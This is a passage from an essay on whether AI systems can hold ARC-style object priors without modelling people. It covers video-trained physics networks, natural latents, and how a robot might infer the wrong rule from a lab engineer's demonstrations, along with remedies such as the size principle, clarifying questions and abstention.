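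The substitution can still give a different answer from the one a person would draw. In this grid, four different lines reach the target in six steps, but ARC accepts only one output. An optimiser that prefers fewer turns goes down, along the bottom row and up to the target. A person might imagine a traveller who walks straight at the target, steps round the wall and returns to the middle row as soon as possible. That line is just as short but has four turns instead of two. A programmer could also write the traveller's habits as a mechanical rule, so the solver could still express the same rules, but it might try them in a different order.

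Optimisation fails more seriously if the traveller has limited knowledge. Suppose the line enters a dead end, turns back and then takes the open route, as if the traveller had not known that the way was blocked. The shortest path doesn't include this detour. A rule such as "always follow the left-hand wall" might reproduce it in some mazes, but in general the solver would have to represent what the traveller knows, which is the beginning of a model of beliefs.

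A reader commenting on Bensinger's transcript suggested, as a compromise, limiting a system's understanding of people to that of a five-year-old. A stricter limit, where the system understands only that agents pursue goals efficiently, would still be enough for the priors ARC lists.

### Where a system gets them

Two systems can share an assumption about objects but have learned very different things about people while acquiring it. The table lists four possible sources of such an assumption.

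| Source | Examples | What it could reveal about people |
|---|---|---|
| Functions written by hand | Icecuber, FairlySymbolic | Which features of a grid the programmers noticed or found useful |
| Puzzles designed by people | HRM, TRM | Which rules people think of, and which examples they choose to show them |
| Human text | Commercial reasoning models | Beliefs, wishes, habits and weaknesses |
| Physical data | Networks trained on video | Possibly very little, but a great deal if people appear in it |

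Hard-coding core knowledge, as Chollet advises, looks like a better way to avoid a model of people than to score well on ARC. A few dozen functions can hold little psychology, and anyone can read them to check. A network trained on puzzles can hold more and is harder to inspect, though the puzzles contain no words or faces. Human text is the worst source for this purpose, because a model that learns about objects from it will also learn about people.

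Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on the task it has to do, not on who provides the feedback. Garrabrant replied that it also depends on what the feedback covers, because feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, but feedback on how the system reached them probably can't. ARC scores only the output grid, which makes its feedback more independent of people, but people chose which output counts as correct.

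### Object permanence from video

If a network could learn about objects by watching them, nobody would need to write the prior by hand or take it from human text. In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues published a deep-learning model of intuitive physics inspired by developmental psychology. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a more general network with no built-in concept of an object.

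V-JEPA trains on videos with parts masked out. One part of the network turns the video into a more abstract representation, and another predicts the missing parts in that representation rather than as pixels. The researchers tested the trained network using the method of the infant experiments. They showed it pairs of videos that were the same except that one contained an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. They used the network's prediction error as a measure of surprise, and the network passed if its error was higher for the impossible video.

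The largest version chose correctly in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys test, compared with about 50% for untrained networks. On two other tests it scored 66% and 62%. A smaller version trained only on tutorial videos scored 86% on the object permanence part of IntPhys and 71% to 72% on the equivalent parts of the other tests. These are best-case figures because Garrido and colleagues chose, separately for each property, how many earlier frames the network could use. They report that fixing this number made little difference. They conclude that a system doesn't need hard-wired core knowledge to acquire an understanding of intuitive physics.

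The network learned only some of what ARC assumes about objects. It did no better than untrained networks at detecting when objects passed through each other or failed to react to a collision, and these abilities are the closest to ARC's contact prior. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself.

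*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt even the successes. Su and colleagues used IntPhys2, a harder test with changing light, natural obstacles and moving cameras, on which people score 96%. A V-JEPA model that had done well in the earlier study, trained on 128 hours of tutorials, scored 54%. A newer one trained on over 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%. A V-JEPA model they trained on 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children scored 50%, the same as guessing.

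The earlier tests included real filmed scenes, so V-JEPA's success was not limited to simple animations. But what it learned did not carry over to the more complex computer-generated scenes of IntPhys2, whereas people's expectations do. Su and colleagues suspect that video alone may not be enough and suggest adding data about the child's own movements. They also point out that 472 hours is far less than a child sees. Their result is evidence against these particular networks and datasets, but it doesn't show that anyone has to hard-code the prior.

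The content of the videos matters as much as the scores in judging whether a system can have these priors without a model of people. Garrido and colleagues used three collections: one of human activities such as basketball and ironing, one of simple actions such as throwing or uncovering something, and one of tutorials, for instance on cooking. Tutorials make up about 98% of the total by length. Most of this footage probably shows people or at least their hands, and people chose what to film. Representing what a cook is trying to do would help a network predict what happens next in a cooking video.

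When the researchers trained V-JEPA on each collection separately, the tutorials gave the best results and the simple actions gave results close to chance. The amount of video doesn't seem to explain this, since 128 hours of tutorials were enough for good results and the simple-action videos probably total more. But the collections differ in too many ways to tell whether the presence of people mattered. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn some object permanence without having it built in, but not that it can do so from data without people. Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested computer-generated environments as a source of data less likely to produce models of people than text and video made by people.

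### Whether an object prior is itself about people

Even an object prior learned from data that involves no people might count as a thin human model, because people use the same assumption when they decide which rule is simple. ARC gives this view some support. Objects in ARC can overlap, multiply and change colour, and FairlySymbolic's designers used puzzles made by people to work out its settings for dividing up a grid. Anyone who knew those settings could better guess what a puzzle designer had in mind.

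People's sense of which rules are simple also reflects their own abilities. Chollet describes experiments with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of points. People do this nearly perfectly when there are few points on a flat surface. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude method that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks differ by a single word in a language for optimisation problems. A solver that treats "shortest" as far more likely than "longest" may therefore have learned something about people, though efficient routes are also common in nature.

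On the opposite view, an object prior describes the world, and people share it because they live in that world. Chollet argues that evolution can pass on only a limited amount of information, and only about features of the environment that stay the same for a very long time. He therefore expects core knowledge to be ancient and largely shared with other species, especially other primates. Garrido and colleagues cite evidence of similar expectations about objects in primates, marine mammals, crows and chicks. In their own tests, V-JEPA and people tended to do worse on the same kinds of hidden events, although nobody had trained the network to imitate people's answers.

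The two views are partly about different things. That a hidden object continues to exist is a fact about the world, and a chick can use it. That a puzzle designer would sooner recolour the largest object than the third-largest is a fact about people. Kumar and Garrabrant, and later Garrabrant and Shah, discussed human models in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells you about another. By that measure alone, any accurate belief about objects would count as partly a model of people, since people hold it too. A better measure would be

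I(system's prior ; people's prior | physical world),

the information the system's prior gives about people's beyond what the physical world already explains. If the system and people had each learned about objects from the world independently, this would be zero. If the system had learned from human puzzles, it would usually be positive. Nobody can calculate it for a real system, but it separates the permanence of objects from the habits of puzzle designers.

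### Concepts that any mind might share

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed, goes further by claiming that many different kinds of mind in the same environment will converge on roughly the same concepts. If it is true, a system could have our concept of an object without having learned anything from us. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a limited version in *Natural Latents*.

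They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each learner's variable must account for everything that connects the observations, so that someone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it can also be worked out from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. It can be worked out from any large part of the gas, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about the details of one part from another.

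The theorem is that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable always determines it. This is because Bob's variable contains whatever the two observations have in common, which includes Alice's variable. The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice's is certain to be recoverable from his only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

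An ARC grid might contain a red object with a grey bar across its middle. If the two visible halves have only colour in common, the object's colour is a natural latent, because each half reveals it. If X₁ and X₂ are two demonstration pairs, the puzzle's intended rule is not a natural latent, because neither pair determines it. In the ConceptARC task where Claude went wrong, the row 2 4 7 with the answer 4 fits both "take the middle colour" and "take the second smallest number". The theorem therefore does not guarantee that another solver's representation of the pairs contains the intended rule. If each observation contained hundreds of varied examples, the rule would come much closer to meeting the conditions for a natural latent.

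The theorem has other limits. Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist. Where they don't, the theorem doesn't resolve a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal concepts. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into observations in the same way, and a solver that reads a grid as a string of digits may divide it differently from a person who sees it as a picture.

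Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees less than an ARC solver needs. Bob may use the raw cells of X₁ as his variable, and he could then work out the object's colour without any concept of an object. He would also have no reason to prefer rules about objects to other rules that fit, and a prior has to supply that preference.

The evidence that minds converge in practice is also less independent than it looks. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a few examples and neural networks appear to contain concepts people can recognise. But babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, and today's best-known networks learned largely from text and pictures that people made.

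If the hypothesis is right, models of people are also harder to avoid. Most video shows people, so a system that arrives at our concept of an object by watching cooking tutorials might arrive at our concept of a person in the same way.

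## Specifying a task by examples for a system whose priors differ from ours

Suppose somebody builds the kind of system Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, with good assumptions about objects and physical processes but no representation of what people think or want. Its users still have to tell it what to do. Chollet expected demonstrations to work for a machine that shares its users' priors, but this one shares only some of them, so it may infer the wrong task from a demonstration, as in the following invented example.

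### Three tubes from the front row

A laboratory robot works with a rack of tubes in four rows of four. An engineer keeps DNA samples in the front row and living cells in the other three. The DNA has to go into a heating block, but heat would kill the cells. The robot can detect where a tube is but not what it contains. The engineer wants the robot to heat a tube if it is in the front row and otherwise leave it alone.

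She gives three demonstrations. Each time she puts one tube in the front row, in a different column, and moves it to the heating block. She doesn't think to demonstrate with a tube that should stay where it is.

As in the earlier two-language example, suppose the robot's language has eight instructions of 3 bits each. Moving a tube to the heating block takes one instruction, so the rule "heat every tube" is 3 bits long. The engineer's rule needs two more instructions, one to read the tube's row and one to stop unless it is the front row, so it is 9 bits long. The robot therefore favours "heat every tube" by 2^6 = 64 to 1.

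| | Position of the tube | Engineer's rule | Shorter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | Front row, column 1 | Heat | Heat |
| Demonstration 2 | Front row, column 2 | Heat | Heat |
| Demonstration 3 | Front row, column 4 | Heat | Heat |
| Test | Front row, column 3 | Heat | Heat |
| Later input | Back row, column 3 | Leave | Heat |

If the engineer tests the robot on the one front-row place she hasn't used, it passes. It then heats the first tube of cells it handles. Beger and colleagues found a similar failure in ConceptARC, where unintended rules lay behind correct answers, but here the mistake destroys the cells.

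A colleague watching the demonstrations might well have guessed the right rule without knowing what was in the tubes. If the engineer wanted every tube heated, it would be odd for her to demonstrate with only the front row. The robot can't make this inference, because it treats the demonstrations as facts about tubes and ignores that somebody chose them.

### What the choice of examples reveals

The simplest way to use this information is the size principle, an idea from research on how people generalise. Suppose the engineer picks each demonstration at random from the places where the tube should be heated under her rule. If her rule covers only the front row, there are 4 places and any particular series of three has a probability of (1/4)^3 = 1/64. If it covers the whole rack, there are 16 places and the probability is (1/16)^3 = 1/4,096. The demonstrations therefore favour the narrow rule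 by 4^3 = 64 to 1.

If she chose without regard to the rule, for instance by taking whichever place was closest, the demonstrations are equally probable under both rules, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and they favour neither.

In this example, the 64-to-1 ratio from the size principle exactly cancels the robot's preference for the shorter rule. The table gives the odds for the engineer's rule against "heat every tube" as she adds front-row demonstrations, assuming she may use the same place more than once.

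| Front-row demonstrations | Robot assumes she picks from the places her rule covers | Robot assumes her choice is unrelated to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 64 | 1 to 64 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 64 |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 64 |
| 6 | 64 to 1 | 1 to 64 |

The last column shows what a learner loses by ignoring how the person chose the demonstrations. Even a thousand demonstrations from the front row would not change its conclusion.

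### Examples as communication

The size principle assumes that the engineer picks examples at random, but people usually choose examples that they think will help. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) took this into account when designing a program synthesiser, a system that searches for a program to fit a user's examples. Their method starts with a literal listener, which gives equal probability to every program that fits the examples. It then models a speaker who tends to choose examples from which the literal listener would recover the right program. Finally, a second listener infers from the examples which program such a speaker probably had in mind.

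Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four cells in which an unbroken segment is filled. The speaker reveals that the second and third cells are filled. Four segments fit, because the filled segment could be just those two cells or could also include the first cell, the fourth or both. The literal listener gives each segment a 25% probability. The second listener gives 31% to the two-cell segment and between 19% and 28% to each of the others, because a speaker describing a longer segment would more often have revealed its ends.

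Forty-eight people recruited online tested the method. Each person saw a pattern of chickens, pigs and pebbles on a 7×7 grid and had to place as few symbols as possible to get a "robot" to reproduce it. The robot chose among 17,976 patterns and showed its best guess after every symbol. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the robot that used the second listener, and 77% found it easier to work with.

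Participants' comments suggest why. With the second listener, they could mark the corners of a pattern and leave the rest to the robot, but with the literal one they had to place pebbles, which stand for empty space, to show where the pattern ended. A pebble outside the pattern serves the same purpose as a demonstration in which the engineer leaves a tube in the rack. She omitted that demonstration because, like these participants, she expected her choice of examples to convey the same information.

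A robot that relies on this expectation can also infer the wrong rule. Suppose the engineer does want every tube heated and uses the front row only because it is closest. A robot that applies the size principle will assign increasing probability to the narrow rule and leave the other 12 tubes unheated.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to wrongly assume that a person is teaching it or to wrongly assume that they are not. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A person who is trying to teach will cross the grass if it is allowed, to show the robot that it is. Someone who just wants to reach the goal may take the pavement even if the grass is allowed, so a robot that assumes it is being taught could wrongly conclude that walking on the grass is not allowed.

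A robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching it can never do better than a literal robot, which assumes no teaching, when that assumption is wrong. The proof needs two conditions: each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, and the literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person. Under the first condition, no robot can beat the literal one with an ordinary person. The literal robot therefore does at least as well with a teacher as the robot that expects a teacher does with an ordinary person.

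Milli and Dragan also used recorded demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom knew that another person would learn from their demonstrations. The robots had to infer which colours of tile on a grid were dangerous. The literal robot did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching, even on demonstrations from people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts a robot that expects them all to do it.

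This seems to conflict with the study by Pu and colleagues, but their participants saw the robot's guess after every symbol and could correct it or adapt to it. The people in Milli and Dragan's data had no such feedback. An assumption about how people choose examples is probably much safer when they can see the robot's guesses.

### Whether this is already a human model

The size principle on its own provides very little information about people. It describes a process that picks examples from a set, and that process could equally be a machine dispensing samples. A robot can therefore use the principle without representing any belief or wish.

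The method of Pu and colleagues goes further. Its imagined speaker wants to convey a program and chooses examples by predicting how a listener will interpret them. A representation of this speaker is a small human model. Pu and colleagues derived it from general principles of communication, without data about real users, so it contains nothing about people's tastes, habits or weaknesses. But representing someone who predicts a listener's conclusions is a first step towards the kind of reasoning that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

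*Pedagogical learning* (2017) proposes the larger step of collecting data on how human teachers generate examples in a given field and giving the learner a model of that process. The paper warns that a teacher's errors might then be especially harmful, because the learner expects every example to be helpful.

Developers can also build in such an assumption without thinking of it as an assumption about people. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a system that learns to infer programs from examples. During training, each program is paired with inputs relevant to its logic, drawn from a distribution that depends on the program. A network trained this way could learn to use the choice of inputs as a clue to the program, even though nobody gave it a model of how teachers choose examples.

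One way to avoid modelling the engineer is to give her a procedure for choosing examples. If the instructions tell her to pick places at random from those her rule covers, the robot needs to assume only that she follows them. This puts the burden on her, and people don't always follow instructions, but anyone can read the instructions and check whether she followed them.

### Similarity to human representations

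Developers could make the learner's concepts more like the teacher's instead of modelling the teacher. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that not every increase in similarity helps.

In their theory, a teacher describes a new object by comparing it with familiar ones, such as by saying which of two it more closely resembles. The learner interprets each comparison using its own sense of similarity. If the learner disagrees with the teacher on each comparison with probability ε, it needs 1/(1 − H(ε)) times as many comparisons, where H(ε) is the binary entropy in bits. This entropy is 0 if the learner always agrees with the teacher and 1 if it agrees half the time.

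With 10% disagreement, the learner needs about 1.9 times as many comparisons, and with 40% about 34 times as many. At 50% it can't learn at all. With 90% disagreement the factor is 1.9 again, because the learner can reverse every comparison. The theory therefore predicts that learners moderately similar to people will need the most examples.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 computer-vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They measured how well each model learned new categories of picture from between 1 and 80 examples per category. The models most similar to people did best, followed by the least similar, and those in the middle did worst. Similarity explained about 20% of the differences in learning from a single example. The effect was weaker for handwritten digits, which look very different from the pictures used to measure similarity.

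The result weakens the match claim, since a learner can do fairly well with representations unlike ours. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity to people is often sufficient for learning from little data but isn't necessary. The result also suggests that adding a few human concepts to a system whose own concepts are very different could make it worse, though comparing existing models can't show what changing one of them would do.

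The theory's account of the least similar learners requires them to know something about the teacher, because a learner can reverse a teacher's comparisons only if it knows that they are usually the wrong way round. The vision models may have succeeded for a different reason, since a classifier trained on a few labelled pictures only needs features that separate the categories, and these can be quite unlike the features people notice.

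The engineer's problem also differs from the one these models faced, because she worries about inputs unlike her examples. The closest evidence is a test in which models that had learned objects from photographs had to identify sketches of them. By one measure of similarity, the five models most like people identified 48% of the sketches, the five least like people 38%, and the five in the middle 27%. So similarity to people helped most with unfamiliar input, but the models in the middle again did worst.

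### Remedies and the human knowledge they need

Designers of programming-by-example systems have dealt with ambiguous examples for decades, mostly without worrying about whether their solutions contain knowledge of people.

One remedy is to write a ranking of rules for the field. Gulwani's *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (2011) describes the method behind FlashFill, the Excel feature that reformats a column of text from an example or two. The method uses a small language of text operations and ranks the programs that fit the examples. The ranking in a later version cut the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48.

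A ranking based on simple principles can still go wrong. Pu and colleagues describe a similar system that penalised programs for containing fixed text. Given "Richard Feynman" and the output "Mr Feynman", it took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". Microsoft's patent *Ranking for inductive synthesis of string transformations* describes how a system can learn the ranking from a set of training tasks. Such a ranking reflects what spreadsheet users tend to want. For the robot, a designer could rank rules that mention rows highly because engineers often organise racks by row. This is a fact about engineers, but a narrow one that anybody can inspect.

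A system can use more examples without knowing anything about people, but they have to be the right examples. If the engineer picked places at random from the whole rack and showed the correct action for each, three demonstrations would all fall in the front row only one time in 64. Any other result would rule out "heat every tube". Random choice is less useful for rare exceptions. If only one of the 16 places held cells, three random demonstrations would miss it 82% of the time.

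The engineer could also say when her rule applies. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), people taught a system by demonstrating and talking. Seven of them ended up with programs that scored below 80% on correctness or completeness before any feedback. Three of the seven hadn't explained their reasons, and the other four had considered only one outcome, as the engineer did. But a system that learns from spoken explanations has to understand language, and systems usually learn language by training on human text.

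The robot could instead ask about an input on which the rules that still fit the examples disagree. It can find one by comparing the rules, without a model of the engineer. Asking "Should I heat this tube in the back row?" would have saved the cells. If the robot is also considering "the front two rows" and "the front three rows", two well-chosen questions are enough to tell all four rules apart.

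*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with SmartLabel, a tool that learns programs for tasks such as editing batches of photos. SmartLabel also allows for errors in perception. For example, if a vision network overlooks a baseball bat in a photo, a naive system may discard the right program because its output doesn't match the user's. SmartLabel found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, after an average of 4.9 rounds of questions.

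These tests used simulated users who always answer correctly, whereas real people make mistakes. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, had 18 computer science students answer questions from such tools. The students were right 64.1% of the time when they had to supply the correct output for a given input, and 88.5% of the time when a tool called Socrates asked them multiple-choice questions about what the program should do in general. But Socrates relies on more human knowledge, because it prefers questions that people should find simple and uses the language model GPT-4o to put them into English. The robot's question about the back row is simple enough to be worded with a fixed template instead of a language model.

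The number of questions a system needs depends on its prior. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) proves that if every answer supplies at least one bit of information, a system that initially gives the intended program a probability of 1/1,024 needs at most 10 questions. Each further halving of that probability adds at most one question. A system can therefore correct a mismatch between its prior and the user's with fairly few questions. By comparison, each additional bit in the Occam bound required about seven more random examples.

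However, their method stops as soon as one group of equivalent programs has a probability above one half, so it can return a wrong program that fits every answer so far and is more probable than the intended one. The robot starts with odds of 64 to 1 (98.5%) in favour of "heat every tube", so under this stopping rule it would ask nothing and heat the cells. Chan and Cotterell take their prior from a language model, which makes such confident errors less likely but brings in the human text that the robot's designers wanted to leave out. They report that the model's poorly calibrated probabilities still limit the method's accuracy. SmartLabel and Socrates use a safer stopping rule and keep asking until all the remaining candidates behave alike. This works only if the list of candidates is finite and contains the intended rule, which Barnaby, Ding and colleagues ensured in their tests.

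Another remedy is to show the engineer the rule. If the robot's language is small and hand-written, she might notice that the program never reads the row number, but Barnaby, Chen and colleagues point out that reading a program is a significant hurdle for people who can't code. *ValiAssist* (2026) instead shows where the rule applies, for instructors who correct automatically generated feedback on students' programs. An instructor's correction shows what should change but not when the same change should happen again, so the instructor inspects the cases in which the inferred rule holds. The engineer's demonstrations leave out the same information. A diagram of the rack with all 16 places lit up would show her the error immediately, and the robot could draw it without knowing anything about her. With millions of possible inputs, though, only a selection could be displayed. If developers keep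 adjusting how that selection is made until users approve, they risk what Kumar and Garrabrant feared, a system fitted to its inspectors' judgement.

Finally, the robot could do nothing when it is unsure. A threshold of, say, 95% confidence wouldn't stop it from acting here, because it is 98.5% confident in the wrong rule. Chan and Cotterell prove that their system's final confidence equals its chance of being right if the intended program is drawn at random from the system's prior. That guarantee fails when the user's priors differ from the system's, which is when abstaining matters most.

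A stricter version would act only when every surviving rule up to a certain length gives the same answer. With a limit of 9 bits, the robot would heat the fourth front-row tube if every other surviving rule within the limit gave that answer too, and would leave the cells alone. This needs no human model, but somebody has to choose the limit. Too low a limit excludes the engineer's rule, but if the limit is too high, some odd rule will give a different answer for almost any input, and the robot will almost never act.

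### When the field has its own laws

One could object that ARC exaggerates these problems. Chollet chose its tasks to suit human priors, whereas the symmetries and conservation laws of a laboratory or a circuit board don't depend on people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths similarly write that in fields such as protein folding and drug design, the goal should be alignment with the laws that govern the system rather than with humans.

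A centrifuge spins tubes at high speed and needs equal weights on opposite sides. Suppose an engineer shows a robot how to load one, using two equal tubes in a rotor with six places and always putting the second tube three places after the first. The rules "three places further on" and "directly opposite" both fit the demonstrations. In a rotor with eight places, three places is only 135 degrees, so the first rule would leave the rotor unbalanced. A robot that knows some mechanics can reject that rule without knowing anything about people. In this case a physical prior is better than a human one, since a person who knew nothing about centrifuges might choose either rule.

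The objection is right that a narrow field can eliminate many rules that ARC would leave open. But a person still chooses the demonstrations with a purpose in mind, and the field's laws may give no information about that purpose. A symmetry prior even makes the rule in the rack example harder to infer, because the four rows are physically alike and a system that treats them alike needs additional bits to specify the front one.

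Better physical knowledge wouldn't be enough either. Even if the robot could detect the cells and predict that heating would kill them, it couldn't tell whether to heat them, because laboratories sometimes heat cells on purpose, for instance to sterilise a sample or to release the DNA inside. The designers could add a rule against heating living cells without confirmation, which would be a small, readable piece of knowledge about what people usually want. Otherwise the robot has to ask. If physics and a stated goal determine the answer, as they nearly do for the centrifuge, the engineer hardly needs to demonstrate anything. She needs demonstrations mainly for choices that physics leaves open, where the right answer depends on what she wants.
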